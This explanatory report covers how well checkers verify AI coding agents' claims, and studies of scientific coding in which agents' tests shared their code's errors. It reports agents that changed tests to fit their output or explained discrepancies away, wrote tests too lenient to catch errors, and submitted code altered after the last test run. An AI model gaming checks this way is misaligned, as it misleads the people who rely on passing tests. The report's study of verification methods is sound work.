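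These results don't show that FaithDetector is twice as good at finding false claims. Simple matching rules had already failed on Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's claims, so those claims were probably harder than average. The researchers also asked a narrower question, whether some action in the log supported the claim. But both checkers were language models reading agents' logs, so before using one, a team should test it on claims that people have judged.

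Language models can also make false statements about whether a change includes tests. Dautovi and Wu's tool, VeeReview, looks for evidence in a pull request that someone has checked the change. It uses fixed rules for some facts and a language model, Qwen3-32B, for questions that need interpretation. The model also writes short findings for the reviewer.

In 77 findings about agents' pull requests, the review tool reported that the author had added no test. In 21 of those cases (27 percent), the change contained a test file. These reports came from the tool, so they are not evidence that the agents misreported anything. Some may also have been technically correct, since editing an existing test does not add one.

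The errors were avoidable, because VeeReview had already used a simple rule to search the changed files for tests and had given the model the result. The rule-based verdict on unit tests never changed when the researchers repeated the analysis, while the model's verdicts on other kinds of checking changed in 26 to 39 percent of cases. A rule is cheaper to run and more consistent than a language model for questions such as whether a change includes a test file.

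Dautovi and Wu also counted 147 findings that mentioned CI, 56 of them in pull requests where CI had passed. They did not separate findings that CI had passed from findings that it had failed, so the count does not show how many of the 56 were wrong.

Rules can also be wrong, as the swapped labels in the WatchDog analysis showed. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) used fixed rules to recheck ten fixes announced on their own platform. They confirmed six in the named file, but could not reproduce one of the four failures. A checker therefore needs its own tests, and its users need access to the evidence behind each verdict.

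### When the report is true and the code is wrong

Comparing a report with a log cannot reveal a mistake shared by the code and its tests. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this problem in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. Six models worked on 17 programming tasks, five times each in two agent programs. The models could run and revise their code before submitting it, and the researchers then compared its output with a correct program's.

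Of the 926 submissions, 249 failed. In 71 of those (28.5 percent), the agent had checked its code against a reference calculation that contained the same error or untested assumption. For example, Kimi K3 used the same wrong interpretation of a metal's property in both the program and the expected results. A report that all its tests had passed would have been true, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.

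Language models sorted the failures into categories, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249, so the figure of 71 is approximate. It covers only failed submissions and amounts to about 8 percent of all submissions.

The study found other ways in which passing tests were misleading. In 30 failed submissions, the agent had explained away a discrepancy or changed the test to fit the output instead of correcting the code. In 11, the tests were too lenient to detect meaningful errors. One allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to measure, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In 15, the agent had changed the code after its last test and submitted it without retesting. A log or a CI run on the final version would expose this last problem, but someone would have to read the tests to find the others.

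A separate tester might avoid repeating the author's mistake. Hamdi and colleagues had one model write the code and another write tests from the task description, without seeing the source code or the first model's conversation. Only the tester could approve a submission. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 of 85 when Astra wrote the code alone.

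Part of this gain may have come from running the code, which Astra could not do when it worked alone. Reversing the roles produced almost no benefit, with 75 correct submissions compared with 74 for Fable alone. In all 16 wrong submissions from the two arrangements, the tester had approved the code and all of its tests had passed.
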